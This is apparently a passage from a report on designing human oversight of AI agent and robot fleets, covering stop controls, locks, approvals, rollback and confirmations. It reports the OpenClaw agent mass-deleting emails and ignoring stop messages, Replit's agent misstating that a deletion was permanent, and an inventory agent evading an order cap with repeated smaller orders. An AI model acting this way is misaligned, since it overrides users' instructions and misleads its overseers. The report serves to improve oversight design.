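At least one robot got closer to the target in 98% of the tasks. More than half of the robots survived in nearly 94% of the tasks, but more than half reached the target in only about 67%. These figures don't show that the design reduced errors, because nobody did the same tasks with a different interface. The robots also searched on their own, so some would probably have got closer without any help.

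### Does a fuller screen overload the operator?

Critics of such displays usually object that operators already have too much to look at. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) measured how people cope when the number of things to watch keeps changing. Across two studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The swarm had between 4 and 24 drones and could grow or shrink from one clip to the next.

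Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, people rated their workload as equal or lower after a small increase and equal or higher after a small decrease. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as strain that lingers from the larger swarm, but the same pattern would appear if people kept each rating close to the one before. Small changes had no clear effect on accuracy, but it fell when the swarm grew by eight drones at once and rose when the swarm shrank by eight.

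The researchers suggest adding robots a few at a time. A warehouse that starts its agents at the beginning of a shift could easily do this. They did not compare displays, but they point out that software could often flag a lost drone automatically. When software can do this, supervisors shouldn't have to watch for lost drones themselves.

Hunt and colleagues also describe earlier research on summaries such as heatmaps, which can reduce workload by hiding individual robots, although operators often still needed to see individual robots to diagnose a fault. That favours a screen that shows the group by default and one agent on request. The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Walker's display added up to 40 shadows to the map and improved results because the shadows showed operators where to aim. Narayanan and Feigh's short explanation of the conflicting agents did harm, apparently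 because it gave people a reason to stop checking.

### Preventing conflicting commands

The two warehouse managers could avoid many of their collisions if the screen showed who was in charge of what. A label beside the staffing agent, such as "evening manager, until 5 p.m.", would be easy to add and would prompt the day manager to phone before moving anyone. It would not help when the managers command different agents whose work interacts. In that case, the label should be on whatever both agents affect. If aisle 9 is labeled as the evening manager's, the day manager will see this before she has the stock agent move the hoses away from it.

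A lock goes further and blocks other people's commands until the holder releases it. But if the evening manager locks aisle 9 and goes to lunch, nobody else can give commands there until he returns. And if he holds aisle 9 and needs the loading doors, while someone else holds the doors and needs aisle 9, both wait forever. Database designers have long dealt with these problems by making locks expire and by making users request everything they need at once. An emergency stop should work even when a lock is held.

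Approvals can go stale in the same way. For example, the day manager might approve a plan to send six people to aisle 9, and the agent might carry it out twenty minutes later, after the queue has gone. Approvals could expire after a fixed time, but a suitable time may be impractically short. If relevant records change at random, on average once every m minutes, the chance of at least one change stays below 10% for only −m × ln(0.9) minutes. That is about 63 seconds when a change comes every ten minutes on average and 13 seconds when one comes every two, so most approvals would expire before anyone used them.

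It is better to make the approval conditional, like the instruction about fourteen people in aisle 9, so that it lapses if the queue falls below, say, five trolleys. A long time limit is still useful in case the approval omits the fact that mattered.

If two commands still conflict despite these controls, an explicit order of priority determines which one takes effect. The agent needs a rule for whose command takes priority, and both managers need to see which command is in effect, or the one who was overruled will assume that hers is. Priority levels that people set for themselves soon lose their value, because everyone considers their own work urgent. The evidence for all these controls is indirect. The collision over Überlingen shows what can happen without a clear order of priority, and pairs who divided up their robots in Whetten's experiment seemed to do well, but neither was a test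 of locks or expiring approvals.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong command

Some wrong commands will get through, and a designer can limit their effects. A preview shows the expected result before the command takes effect. It helps most when it describes the outcome as well as the operation. A manager who orders six people moved to aisle 9 may not realise that this will leave aisle 2 with nobody until 3 p.m. Huang, who criticised approval of single steps in the AI Act, points to programming tools that ask the user to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. A preview can mislead if its forecast is wrong, or if a manager confuses it with the live screen and thinks she has moved people when she hasn't.

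Limiting what each command can do caps the harm from a mistake, even if nobody notices it. For example, the staffing agent could be limited to moving four people per command. The limit also has to cover the total over time, or an agent can get around it with repeated smaller actions, as the inventory agent did with its $9,999 orders.

Staged execution applies a command to a few items, then waits for a check before continuing. Suppose a manager orders new labels for 500 shelves but types the wrong aisle. If the agent changes k of N labels before the check, and the check catches the mistake with probability q, the expected number of wrong labels is k + (1 − q)(N − k). With 20 labels in the first batch and an 80% chance of catching the mistake, that is 20 + 0.2 × 480 = 116 instead of 500. Staging also delays the change and temporarily leaves the building with two labeling systems, which is a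 risk because partly installed changes can cause faults themselves, as one did at Knight Capital.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. For groups of AI agents, the most developed example is AGDebugger, a research tool described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). A user can pause the agents and send a message to one or all of them. The user can also go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the work continue from there. The tool saves each agent's state before every new message and keeps the old version of the conversation so the user can compare it with the new one.

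This lets a user ask what would have happened if an agent had given a clearer instruction. But the reset is only meant to be "good enough". For an agent that browses the web, the tool restores the address and the position on the page, but it can't restore what the website has recorded. If the agent had already submitted an order, the reset would remove the order from the agent's memory but not from the shop's records, and the agent might well order again.

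Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read, take back a password that a stranger has copied, or restore a file that has no backup. A company may recover a payment, depending on the bank and the recipient. An agent's actions are worth sorting by whether they can be undone before the agent starts work, because the user can't rely on the agent to do it. Replit's agent told its user that a deletion was permanent when it wasn't, and an agent could just as easily say that a permanent deletion can be reversed.

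### What the steering tools have shown

The AGDebugger study gives better evidence of what developers want than of how well they steer. Five Microsoft developers reported that they had to read long logs and restart failed runs from the beginning. Six other people then looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that couldn't reset messages. In the main part, eight people had half an hour to steer a failed run to the right answer. All eight had the full tool, so this part can't show how much the tool helps. They also received a list of the agents' errors beforehand, whereas a supervisor would have to diagnose them.

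Magentic-UI, also from Microsoft, lets users edit the agent's plan before it starts and approve risky actions as it works. These controls didn't prevent the mistakes over the aquarium passes. Making an estimate isn't the kind of risky action that triggers an approval request, so users had too little reason to intervene, even though they had enough control to do so.

*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robot fleets that gives the operator four kinds of request. She can add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. Software then forms teams and coordinates the robots within each team. In one simulated case, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. An operator who works at this level can't micromanage a robot by accident, but each command affects many more robots, and its effects are harder to foresee.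 The designers conclude that the system suits disaster relief, but completing tasks in a simulation doesn't show whether the operator's requests were good ones. The system is also built around a single operator, so it can rank missions by priority but not commands from different operators.

A related system asks for the operator's attention only when certain events occur. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cut interventions by 77% and physiological stress by 49%, and completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. These measurements don't isolate the effect of the interface, because the system also plans much better than the alternatives, which gives the operator less to correct. Even with this "sparse" oversight, a single operator used the interface 140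 times in one eleven-minute simulation with 40 robots, or about once every five seconds. A low number of interventions would also be a poor goal on its own, since a system could achieve it by not alerting the operator when it should.

### How much should a corrective message specify?

People steer most language-model agents by typing to them. A manager who suspects a mistake can write "be careful with the stock figures" or spell out what is wrong, and the two messages have very different effects.

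In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1,000 decisions that it could make only by questioning other agents. In one, it had to find out whether any of three candidates qualified to run a mine, and calculate the relocation package. They then made one of the other agents unreliable. That agent either gave information for the wrong context, such as a background check from April when the job required one from March, left out a detail, or didn't answer the first request.

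Replies with information for the wrong context reduced accuracy the most, from 98.7% to 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 96.7% to 90.7% for Claude Opus 5, so a model that was good at the task could still accept a plausible but wrong reply. Agents mostly recovered from a missing reply, which is much easier to notice.

For six openly available models, the researchers then added notes after the faulty reply. The notes became more specific in steps, which might look like this if the staffing agent had relied on an old count of the pickers:

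| The note specifies | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That something is wrong | "One of the replies you received needs another look" | Find the reply and the flaw, and choose a remedy |
| Where | "Look again at the routing agent's reply" | Find the flaw and choose a remedy |
| What | "The routing agent gave you Monday's count, and you need Tuesday's" | Choose a remedy |
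| What to do | "Ask the routing agent for Tuesday's count" | Ask, and revise the plan |

When the information came from the wrong context, four of the six models got close to their normal accuracy as the notes became more specific. The other two, which were weaker, stayed far below theirs even when the note included instructions. When a detail was missing, all six came close to normal with the most specific note. When a reply was missing, five needed little help, and the sixth regained most of its lost accuracy once a note pointed to the unanswered request.

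A general warning had almost no effect on accuracy. The researchers told four of the models in advance that "Some role agents may be unreliable." When Gemma 4 31B received information from the wrong context, the warning raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 13.8%, far below the 90% it reached with reliable colleagues. The other three models did slightly worse with the warning than without it.

A supervisor should name the flaw and the remedy if she knows them, but often she won't. In the experiment, every note was correct because the researchers wrote the notes and had planted the flaws themselves. In real work, a confident message about the wrong flaw could lead an agent to change something that was fine. If the supervisor only suspects that something is wrong with a reply, she can point to it without guessing at the reason. An interface could let her do this by clicking on the reply, which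 would at least show the agent where to look. It should also show her what the agent did next, because even perfect instructions weren't enough for the two weakest models.

### A stop control that doesn't depend on the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) described on his blog, show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued until she ran to its host computer and ended its processes.

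The account rests on Yue's own posts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists it as something she reported. She says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and that her instruction got lost. However, the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." She had just repeated the instruction in her question, so that reply is poor evidence of what the agent had retained earlier.

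The deletions began because the agent lost the instruction, but that doesn't explain why three messages failed to end them. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* reports that someone told Yue the single word "stop" would have worked. According to OpenClaw's current instructions, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the program itself ends the run if a message consists only of a phrase from a fixed list. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model as guidance, which it takes into account at its next step.

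The chat box therefore had two functions that looked the same to the user. All three of Yue's commands are on the list of stop phrases now, but they may not have been then. A copy of one OpenClaw code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that the list grew from six single words to twenty phrases, including the new entries "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The copy doesn't establish which version Yue was running, but the change is consistent with what happened to her.

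A longer list of stop phrases is an improvement but still the wrong kind of control, because a panicking user could easily type something that isn't on it, such as "Stop deleting my emails". The current instructions also omit "wait", which was on the earlier list. A stop button is better because the user doesn't have to word a command. It should end the agent's process or withdraw its access to the email account, without going through the model, and then confirm that the agent has stopped. It also has to be within reach, which for Yue meant on her phone. OpenClaw still instructs users to ask the agent to end background processes.

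The stop button for a group of agents has to stop all of them. A second control should stop a single agent, and the two labels should be hard to confuse.

The instruction not to act had the same weakness as the stop messages, because it was only text. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file. Such a file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains, but the agent still has to follow the rule. If the agent had been able to read the emails but not delete them, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm.

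Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, which is a form of staged execution. The trial gave her confidence but couldn't reveal a failure that depended on the size of the real inbox. Running a first batch is a good way to catch mistakes that affect every item, but it can easily miss those that appear only at full scale.

### When confirmations help and when they become routine

Asking "are you sure?" before every command is the easiest protection to build, but it loses its effect the fastest. Anthropic's testers caught a shrinking share of dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. Suppose a manager gives 200 commands in a shift, ten of which she couldn't undo, and each confirmation takes five seconds. Confirming all 200 takes almost 17 minutes, and at the testers' later rate she would eventually catch only about one mistake in twenty. Confirming only the ten takes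 50 seconds and, at the testers' early rate, catches about one in six. Even that rate is too low for confirmations to replace limits on what commands can do.

What people are asked to confirm matters, as well as how often they are asked. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than requests for single actions. Some of that gap must exist because people often want to change a plan to suit their taste. But a plan also shows what the steps will lead to, which a request to run one command doesn't.

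Friction can also make a person's own overrides harder, which helps only if it deters more bad overrides than good ones. The earlier reviewer of 1,000 decisions made 40 good overrides and 95 bad ones, lowering accuracy from 95% to 89.5%. If a delay made her give up half of her overrides regardless of quality, accuracy would be about 92%, better than before but worse than with no review. If she instead had to write down what she knows that the agent doesn't, and then kept 30 of her good overrides and only 20 of her bad ones, accuracy would rise to 96%.

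These figures are invented. Giving a required reason could become a habit too, with people typing "looks wrong" every time. The extra effort can also discourage people from making corrections the company needs, as it did when people checked AI-suggested labels. Similarly, the enforced wait in Walker's experiment made people interfere less but didn't make them more successful.

Friction is therefore most useful before a command that is hard to undo and can safely wait a few seconds. A stop usually meets neither condition. A manager who pauses the agents by mistake loses a few minutes, but having to confirm the pause gives a real failure more time to grow. Confirmation makes more sense before the agents restart, when the manager has time to check what they left half finished and how much postponed work is about to arrive.
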